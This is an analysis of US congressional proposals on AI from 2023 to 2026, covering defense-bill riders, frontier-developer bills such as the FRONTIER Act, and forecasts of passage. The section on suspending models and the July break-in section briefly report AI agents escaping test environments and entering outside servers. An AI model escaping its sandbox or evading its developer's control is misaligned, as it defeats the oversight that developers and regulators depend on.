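The same announcement lists an extension of the Defense Production Act. The extension means Congress preserved the power President Biden used to require reports from developers of the largest AI models, although the announcement does not mention AI developers.

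The act also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI systems, including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Like most AI provisions in earlier defense acts, this provision gives officials a task and places no duty on private developers.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the committee's summary. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes about the war in Iran and the firing of senior officers.

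The table below tracks the best-documented AI provisions through both years. A dash means it is unclear whether that chamber's text included the provision.

| Provision | Fiscal year | House text | Senate text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | 2026 | No | Yes | Dropped |
| Override of state AI laws | 2026 | No | No | Left out |
| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | 2026 | – | – | Enacted |
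| Steering committee on future AI | 2026 | – | – | Enacted |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 2027 | No | Manager's amendment | Reportedly agreed |
| Chip Security Act | 2027 | No | Manager's amendment | Reportedly agreed |
| MATCH Act | 2027 | No | Manager's amendment | Reportedly agreed |
| Command for autonomous systems | 2027 | – | Committee text | Undecided |

Two of the four provisions from fiscal 2026 survived. The exact 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about 7 to 93 percent, so it is nearly useless as a forecast. The rate is also biased, because journalists write about the provisions that people fight over. Fiscal 2027 has no survival rate yet, but if the reports are right, all three chip bills will survive.

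Calculating a proper survival rate would require counting every AI provision in either chamber's bill and checking whether each one made it into the final act. The Emerging Technology Observatory found 37 AI sections in the fiscal 2026 act, but that supplies only the numerator. If the two chambers' bills had contained 60 different AI provisions and all 37 came from them, the survival rate would be 62 percent. With 120 provisions, it would be 31 percent. A researcher could calculate the actual rate from the texts of H.R. 3838 and S. 2296 and the negotiators' list of provisions not adopted.

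In these cases, approval from the committee chairs and the White House's willingness to fight seem to have mattered more to a rider's survival than a vote by the full House or Senate. The full Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators dropped it. Neither chamber had passed the three chip bills when leaders reportedly agreed to include them. This casts doubt on the common practice of treating a floor vote as the best sign that a rider will survive.

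### Why export controls get further than duties on developers

Few committees have to agree to an export bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act went to one committee in each chamber: House Foreign Affairs, whose chair had written the bill, and Senate Banking. The much broader American Leadership in AI Act went to seven committees in the House alone.

Export bills also fit the subject of a defense bill, because supporters can argue that American chips would help China's military. Banks and Warren united around that argument, though they agree on little else in economic policy. Export bills also avoid conflict with state law, because states do not license exports, whereas almost any federal rule for developers raises the question of whether it should replace rules that states have already passed.

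Export restrictions also affect industry unevenly. Chipmakers lose customers, but American AI developers gain if their Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Khawam notes that some leading developers have endorsed the restrictions, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A testing requirement would burden the developers themselves, and no rival American industry is pushing for one on the same scale.

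Finally, export bills can build on existing law. Congress has passed four broad laws on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses since 1949, and the Commerce Department decides on licenses under the latest. A new export bill only has to specify which licenses the department must refuse. For a rule on testing AI models, Congress would have to choose an agency, define the models and decide what counts as passing. Congress has also changed export controls through a defense act before. In the fiscal 1999 NDAA, it responded to worries about technology reaching China by classifying commercial satellites as defense articles and moving control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

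The GAIN AI Act also had most of these advantages and still failed, so they cannot explain why the outcome seems to have changed. They do help explain how chip limits reached the final negotiations in both years. The most obvious difference is the scandal at Nvidia, but Senate leaders had put the stricter bills into their amendment four months before the scandal broke.

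## 2023-2026: bills to regulate the developers of the most capable models

As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not enacted any binding requirement aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Three bipartisan pairs have tried to write one since 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Only one of their bills, Thune and Klobuchar's, has cleared a committee. It did so in July 2024 and expired when that Congress ended.

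The proposals became narrower and stricter between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 both pairs of senators wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition or decisions about jobs. The main proposals of 2026 deal with catastrophic risks from a few very large models, and several would let the government stop a company from releasing or running such a model. Some would also override state laws on the same subject.

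### From a license to a test

In September 2023, Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a one-page outline. A company would have needed a license from a new oversight body to develop a sophisticated general-purpose model like GPT-4, or a model for a high-risk use such as facial recognition. To keep the license, it would have had to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. People harmed by an AI system could also have sued.

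Two years later the senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would set up a testing program at the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, instead of requiring licenses or creating a new regulator. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

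The 2025 bill keeps the substance of the outline's compulsory testing but drops licensing. This weakens the proposal in an important way, because a licensing body can refuse a company whose model is dangerous, whereas the bill only requires developers to submit to the tests and sets no score that a model must reach. The bill also drops the right to sue, but it adds a specific threshold and fine.

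The tests would cover the risk of incidents such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By September 2026, Hawley was saying that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up" so that it would continue.

### From self-certification to blocking a release

Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sorted AI systems by purpose instead of computing power in their AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023. Companies using "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, would have had to send reports on them to the Commerce Department. For "critical-impact" systems, including some used in critical infrastructure, companies would have had to assess the risks and certify their own compliance with federal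 standards. The bill did not provide for government testing of models before release.

The senators returned to the subject in 2026, when Thune was majority leader and Ted Cruz had joined the talks. They had not published a text by mid-September, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the terms that Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks:

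- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe.
- A company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

A duty of care sets an aim without listing the steps a company must take, so its strength depends on who decides whether a developer has done enough. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

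The draft is far stronger than the 2023 bill for the companies it covers. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies with models of the kind covered. The 2023 bill might also have applied to thousands of businesses that use AI to screen tenants or job applicants, but the draft would apparently give them no new duties. Aides told Roll Call that the draft builds on the 2023 bill, but in the reported terms, only the idea of holding AI companies accountable has clearly survived.

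### The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would also have had to report safety incidents, undergo audits, and hire a licensed private organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The draft would have barred these companies from punishing whistleblowers.

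The draft also covered subjects from older bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft reused text from the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would put the government's AI testing center, CAISI, into law. *The Great American AI Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists a section on the National AI Research Resource, the subject of another bill that died in January 2025. The draft would have had CAISI run the new safety rules and authorized $100 million a year for it. The Trahan office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives CAISI's current appropriation as $15 million.

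Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, accepted real duties for developers in the draft, and Trahan accepted limits on the states. Few groups were satisfied. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it", and advised Congress not to pass it in that form. The institute thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

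The sponsors moved somewhat in that direction. On July 23 they introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. *Congress moves at tech pace* (Parshall 2026) compares the two versions in detail. Parshall directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, a research group that was sending the sponsors comments.

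| Point | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Developers with little revenue | Exempt | Must report if they train a large enough model |
| Assessment by a licensed verifier | All large developers | Only the very largest |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Commerce Secretary |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Who runs the rules | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new under secretary, with no money |
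| State laws overridden | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on three subjects, with no end date |

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the change in coverage. The first has no revenue but has spent $3 billion training models above the computing threshold. It would have had no obligations under the June draft, but the July bill would require it to report incidents and publish information about each model. The second has earned $1 billion a year and also spent $3 billion over three years. The June draft would have required it to hire a licensed verifier, while the July bill would require only an annual audit.

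Both deadlines for incident reports match those in state laws, California's SB 53 (15 days) and New York's RAISE Act (72 hours). Provisions can therefore move from a state law to a federal bill that would override it. Someone who compared only bills in Congress would miss this.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the Energy Department bill and adds two higher tiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office sets out the tests for each, with revenue and spending totaled over the previous 36 months.

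- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started training, a model above the threshold. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, pay for an independent audit every year, and register with the Commerce Department.
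- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. They must also hire a licensed verifier. Parshall estimates that this tier has about five companies.

An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are adequate. The verifier's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a large enough benefit could justify a serious risk. The bill leaves the method of measuring benefits and risks to regulations and verifiers.

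A verifier would report at least every six months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the company 14 days to say how it will fix any problems and the verifier another seven to judge the answer. Verifiers would have access to unredacted records and could examine models that a company uses only internally. Access to internal models matters because companies may run their most capable models for months before releasing them.

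Supporters argue that private verifiers can adapt faster than a federal agency. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, says that writing perfect rules and never changing them won't work. A weakness of the approach is that each company chooses its own verifier, as companies choose their financial auditors. The bill tries to limit this problem with conflict-of-interest rules, licenses that the government can revoke, and yearly reports by Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers are independent. But it protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the main penalty for careless work.

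Fines for most violations could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who join the system could bring these cases.

### When the government could suspend a model

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Under the bill, a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. Parshall reads this as covering any escape from a testing environment. If that is right, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company could argue that it still had control because it could shut the agents down.

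Suspending a model would require much more. The Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute in a specified way, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. The procedure has four steps:

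1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, usually after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent, the order can come first.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and the government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days.
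4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

A model could therefore be out of use for 135 days before the first renewal. The company could not go to court until the final order, except to bring constitutional claims. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Parshall points out a gap in the warning system. Only verifiers would have to alert the Secretary to an imminent catastrophe, and only the largest developers would have verifiers. Smaller frontier developers would report incidents to the under secretary, who would not have to pass the reports on. The office would also have no power to demand documents during an investigation.

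The computing threshold could become a second gap, because the under secretary may raise it but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold.

### State laws and Trahan's November revisions

Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" under the June draft, but Roll Call found no such category in the text. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum for state laws into a maximum.

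The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, all related to catastrophic risk: publishing safety information, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. These limits won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

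The override also became permanent in the introduced bill. The June draft had limited it to three years, and Roll Call still described it that way in September. States would lose their powers on enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, in a comment included in *What They're Saying*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

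In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption of state rules and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Parshall warned that if a court struck down the reporting duties, for example on free speech grounds, the ban on state rules might remain with nothing to replace those rules.

By November, Trahan wanted to make the federal rules a minimum and let states keep stricter laws. A state could then require two audits a year where federal law required one. This answers Carson's objection and much of the worry about delay, but it gives up the uniform rules that many Republicans and companies wanted from the deal. When Trahan introduced the bill in July, she promised developers "a single, clear national standard". Obernolte, who has sought uniform rules for years, would now be supporting new duties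 on developers without getting those rules.

### The proposals compared

The next table includes the main rival proposals. A dash means the point is unclear or not addressed. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want the largest models to have a "kill switch". Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two from each party, announced a disclosure bill on September 24 (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In a floor speech on September 15, Senator Maria Cantwell described what she would accept.

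| Proposal | Who is covered | Testing | Incident reports | Enforcement | State laws | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley outline, 2023 | General-purpose models; high-risk uses | Before release | Needed for a license | License; lawsuits | – | Outline |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | – | Ban on deployment; at least $1 million a day | – | Introduced |
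| Thune-Klobuchar bill, 2023 | High-impact and critical-impact uses | By the companies | – | Commerce Department | – | Committee approval, 2024 |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, 2026 | Most advanced models | In dispute | – | Power to block releases | Overridden | Unpublished draft |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Over $500 million in revenue | Audits and verifiers | 15 days | Up to $1 million a day | Partly overridden for three years | Discussion draft |
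| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three tiers above 10²⁶ operations | Audits; verifiers for the top tier | 72 hours | Up to $1 million a day; emergency orders | Overridden on three subjects; Trahan later proposed a minimum | Introduced |
| Lieu-Moran bill | Powerful frontier models | – | – | Shutdown orders from Homeland Security | – | No floor action by September |
| Coons-Britt bill, 2026 | Certain AI companies | – | – | Federal Trade Commission | – | Announced |
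| Cantwell's position, 2026 | – | Independent | – | – | No override by a weak federal standard | Floor speech |

The shutdown powers in the Lieu-Moran bill and the FRONTIER Act conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Another law could create an exception only by mentioning that section of the Act. If Congress passed both bills as described, the Homeland Security Department might be unable to use its shutdown power under the Lieu-Moran bill in the emergencies it was meant for.

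The FRONTIER Act went to only two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, and was still pending in Energy and Commerce in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill needs at least some technical corrections. For example, its definition of a frontier developer refers to a "subsection (l)" that doesn't exist. Committees usually fix such errors at a markup.

### From the July break-in to the November election

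News of the Hugging Face break-in came out the same week Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, cited it as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had entered outside systems during tests.

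In the Senate, however, a committee meeting on the AI bill had been planned for before the August recess, but Cruz canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The subject became urgent again in September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

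Trump rejected the warnings on September 14, calling the danger a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson had conceded that "we may need to do something", but on September 15 he said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. None of the bills in the table would impose a general moratorium.

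Thune differed from both men more in tone than in substance. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that he said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" but asked for a "light touch". House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat, wanted to slow the pace of development. He also pointed to Trahan's work as an example of his party's efforts, even though some Democrats disliked the preemption in her bill.

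The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, despite Thune's support and less than three weeks after a report that a bill was imminent. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Cantwell, who was outside the talks, opposed a light-touch approach and wanted independent testing. Cruz said that without a bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

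Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 elections and will take control in January 2027. Sponsors who reintroduce their bills then will face new leaders, and Thune will no longer control the Senate's schedule. Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee until January 2025 and would be the natural choice to lead it again, so the committee should be more receptive to a strong testing requirement. In the House, Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, which may explain why Trahan felt able to ask for more on state laws. Trump will still be able to veto any bill that Congress passes.

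Trump's own position shifted a little in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A reporting rule might be consistent with both statements, but a power to block releases would be harder to reconcile with the second.

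The same day, 26 House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and by Moran, the Republican behind the shutdown bill. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, finds it surprising that as many as seven members are Republicans, given the White House's views. The members plan to propose and endorse bills, and to hold briefings with developers and independent experts after serious incidents. A caucus cannot hold a markup or send a bill to the floor, so its influence will depend on persuading the committees that can.

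On November 30 Amodei published a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. The FRONTIER Act already has some version of each. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. None of the compared bills includes such a wait. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some force because Amodei runs one of the few companies that could easily afford to comply. But the duties in the FRONTIER Act, the closest bill to his plan, fall most heavily on companies as large as his own.

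### What the executive branch did without a statute

In early June 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. This is the closest the executive branch has come to the Blumenthal-Hawley bill. The order keeps the bill's idea of having government experts examine advanced models, but a company can decline without facing a fine or a ban on deployment.

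An order also cannot appropriate funds, as Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* noted when it compared the order with the June draft. The draft would have authorized $300 million for CAISI over three years. The FRONTIER Act dropped that authorization, so even if it passed, Congress would have to fund the new office separately.

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Putting an intelligence official in charge conflicts with what Trahan had said three weeks earlier, that responsibility for AI safety belonged in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

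## What the record implies for forecasts of a federal AI safety law

A law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents has roughly a 30 percent chance of enactment by the end of 2028, with a plausible range of 15 to 50 percent. Congress is far more likely to instruct an agency to study such reporting, at about 80 percent. An executive order requiring such reporting is less likely than a law, at about 20 percent. These are judgments as of December 5, 2026. Past passage rates are a starting point, but no past group of bills is a close match, so much of the estimate depends on how a forecaster weighs the new Congress, the president and the AI incidents of 2026.

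### Statistical models of bill passage

Researchers have used bills' text and sponsors to try to predict which ones will pass. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) tested one such model on 68,863 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015. For each Congress, the model was trained only on data from earlier Congresses.

The text part of the model learned which words tend to occur together in enacted bills and, separately, in failed ones. It scored each sentence of a new bill against both patterns and averaged the results. The context part used facts such as the sponsor's party, seniority and committee posts, the number of cosponsors, and the bill's subject. Nay ran every version twice, once with the bill as introduced and once with the latest available text and data.

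| Information used | AUC, at introduction | AUC, latest data | Brier score, at introduction | Brier score, latest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past passage rate of the chamber | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.029 | 0.021 |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen law a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed bill, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a law as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Someone who gave every bill the overall rate of 3.65 percent would score 0.0365 × 0.9635, or about 0.035. Plain accuracy would be useless here, because predicting that every bill would fail would be right 96 percent of the time.

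For a newly introduced bill, the full model improved on the baseline Brier score by only 17 percent. With the latest data the improvement was 40 percent, but much of that gain probably came from bills that had already advanced. About 87 percent of bills never get a second version, so the existence of a newer text is a sign of progress. For example, the model's estimate of the chance that H.R. 3590 would be enacted rose from 23 percent when it was a short housing bill to 60 percent once it contained the Affordable Care Act.

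At introduction, the bill's text and the size of the sponsor's party in the chamber were similarly strong predictors. Party size favors Trahan over Obernolte from January 2027. *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passage* (Sotoudeh, Porter and Krishnagopal, 2024) cites earlier research showing that the number of cosponsors is a weak sign of success. The CREATE AI Act, for example, died in the 118th Congress with 66 cosponsors. The paper got better results by measuring whether a bill's cosponsors had backed successful bills before.

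Nay's model counts a bill as a failure even if its text became law inside another bill, which seriously limits the model's use for forecasting AI policy. Tax and foreign trade were the subjects that most reduced a bill's predicted chance of enactment, and Nay points out that tax bills in particular often end up inside other bills. The model therefore estimates only the chance that a bill will pass on its own, and few AI provisions have become law that way.

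### Forecasting or remembering

A language model's accuracy on old bills may reflect memory of the outcomes rather than forecasting skill. In *Large Language Models* (2025), Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, short descriptions of 10,000 bills from 1973 to 2016 and asked whether each had passed the House or the Senate. It was right 91.2 percent of the time for the House and 92.5 percent for the Senate.

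Those figures are less impressive given the low passage rates. Only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 percent passed the Senate, so guessing "no" every time would have been right 92.6 percent of the time for the House and 94.0 percent for the Senate.

The researchers then gave the model the first half of each description and asked for the rest. It completed 344 descriptions word for word, which is strong evidence that it had seen them in training. When they told it to ignore everything after a bill's introduction, it still reproduced 330. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using a model with fixed, public weights and testing it on documents published after its release.

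In a newer study, *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcomes of 99 AI bills from several governments, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method identifies correctly.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask only whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
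| Language model with the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Language model with text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several model agents combined | 0.96 |

A forecaster who knew only that a bill was before the US Congress could predict its outcome better than a language model working from its text. But that fact is the same for every federal bill, so it can't help a forecaster of Congress tell which ones are more likely to pass. Adding dated events helped only for the 36 percent of bills that had any on record. The score of 0.96 is suspect because the models were trained after most of the bills were decided. The study's main models also date from 2024 or earlier, so its results are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do.

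### What forecasting crowds expected

Several websites collect public forecasts of federal AI law. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities, Manifold runs markets in play money, and Polymarket uses real money. On Polymarket, a share pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30 percent. Forecasts on these sites have varied widely, largely because the questions differ in which events count.

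The Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers 2026 and had 820 forecasters by July. According to the wording reproduced in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, the new law or order must impose a safety requirement on private AI companies because of their models' general capabilities. Mandatory incident reporting would count, but rules on privacy, copyright or federal purchasing would not.

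Forecasts can change a lot when a question counts executive orders as well as laws. In May 2026, an automated trader on Manifold raised its estimate from 12 to 45 percent, mainly because the White House was studying an order to vet new models before release. The order Trump signed in June made the reviews voluntary, and Metaculus listed the "watered down" order among the reasons for a lower probability.

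To count as an "AI safety bill" on Polymarket, a signed bill must ban certain AI systems, restrict training or use, or require human oversight, according to the rules in ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* This definition differs from what the name suggests, since a law barring chatbots from one kind of business could count, while a law on incident reporting by the most powerful models might not. Riders count, because the rules require only that the signed bill include such a provision.

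The research organization RAND asked a stricter question about 2025 through its Forecasting Initiative. *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* required binding provisions specific to AI and excluded executive orders, new agency rules and research funding. It too would have counted a provision attached to a larger bill.

Questions about overriding state laws have the same problem. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* counts a law that penalizes states for regulating AI, so the Senate's 2025 condition on broadband money would have qualified. It excludes executive orders, but Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* counts executive action if it costs the states that regulate AI more than $10 billion in total.

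| Question | Probability | Do executive orders count? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding AI law by the end of 2025 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 1% at close | No | Did not happen |
| AI safety law or order in 2026 (Manifold, then Metaculus) | 26% in May; 21% in July | Yes | Open |
| Polymarket's "AI safety bill" before 2027 (ClearMarket) | 9% on June 3, 2026 | No | Open |
| Federal preemption law by January 3, 2027 (Manifold, then Manifold) | 38% in November 2025; 24% in March 2026 | No | Open |

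Two other Metaculus questions cover longer periods. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that a law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). In June 2025, forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that the government would have a veto over new frontier models before 2028, according to Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), but only 18 people had made forecasts.

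Few people trade in some of these markets, so one person can move the price. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* recorded the Polymarket price at 30 cents on May 11, 2026, and shows that it fell seven points in one day that month, to 23 cents, on about $150 of trading. Prices can also be out of date. Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* still gave restrictions on pornographic deepfakes a 66 percent chance in February 2026, nine months after Trump signed the Take It Down Act.

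The forecasts sometimes conflict. In June 2026, traders in another Manifold market put the chance of mandatory licensing or vetting for the most advanced models that year at about 35 percent. Such a law would almost certainly satisfy the broader Metaculus question, but the Metaculus forecast was only 21 percent the next month. One trader in the licensing market thought 15 to 18 percent was more realistic because the market's rules excluded executive orders.

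### A question with a clear answer

A forecast needs a question that someone could settle without argument. One version is: *By December 31, 2028, will a federal statute require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the federal government?*

To count as a federal AI safety law here, a statute must impose a compulsory duty on companies because they train highly capable models. The duty can be enacted on its own or as part of another law. Executive orders, contract terms, voluntary programs and agency rules under existing statutes do not count.

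The president's signature settles the question, even if companies start reporting later. That delay can last years. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 required companies that run systems such as pipelines and power grids to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, once an agency had written the detailed rules. Four years later, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which warned that the phrase "critical safety incident" in AI proposals could cause the same problem. A separate question about whether companies are actually filing reports would therefore deserve a lower probability.

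The deadline also matters because it falls three days before the next Congress ends, at the busiest time for large bills. The fiscal 2021 NDAA became law on January 1, 2021, and a bill enacted on the same date in 2029 would miss the deadline by a day.

### Choosing a starting rate

The available reference classes, the groups of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability, give very different answers.

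| Past cases | Success rate | Main weakness as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| All bills, 2001–2015 | 3.6% alone; about 6–7% with hitchhikers | Includes thousands of bills that nobody expected to pass |
| Bills mainly about AI, 2021–2022, enacted alone | 1 of 34 | The success only trained federal staff |
| AI bills approved by a Senate committee, July 2024 | 0 of 10 that term; 1 of 10 since | Most placed no duty on companies |
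| All Senate bills past committee, 2017–2022 | 31–47%, alone or inside another law | Many are minor |
| Best-known AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 NDAA talks | 2 of 4 | Press coverage decided the selection |
| Congresses that bound frontier developers, 2017–2026 | 0 of 5 | Very few cases; the fifth ends in January |

Privacy and child safety bills are closer in substance to an AI safety law, because they would also put costly duties on large technology companies. Such a bill can get far without becoming law. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, objected that it would weaken protections in her state. In June 2024 the committee canceled a markup of a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act.

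The Kids Online Safety Act got further. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 as part of a package in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the term ended. In June 2026 the House passed a different package, the KIDS Act, which had not become law by August. Strong industry support doesn't guarantee success either. In July 2025 the House passed the Clarity Act, which would give the cryptocurrency industry the federal rules it wants. Polymarket traders put its chance of becoming law at 5 percent in October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026).

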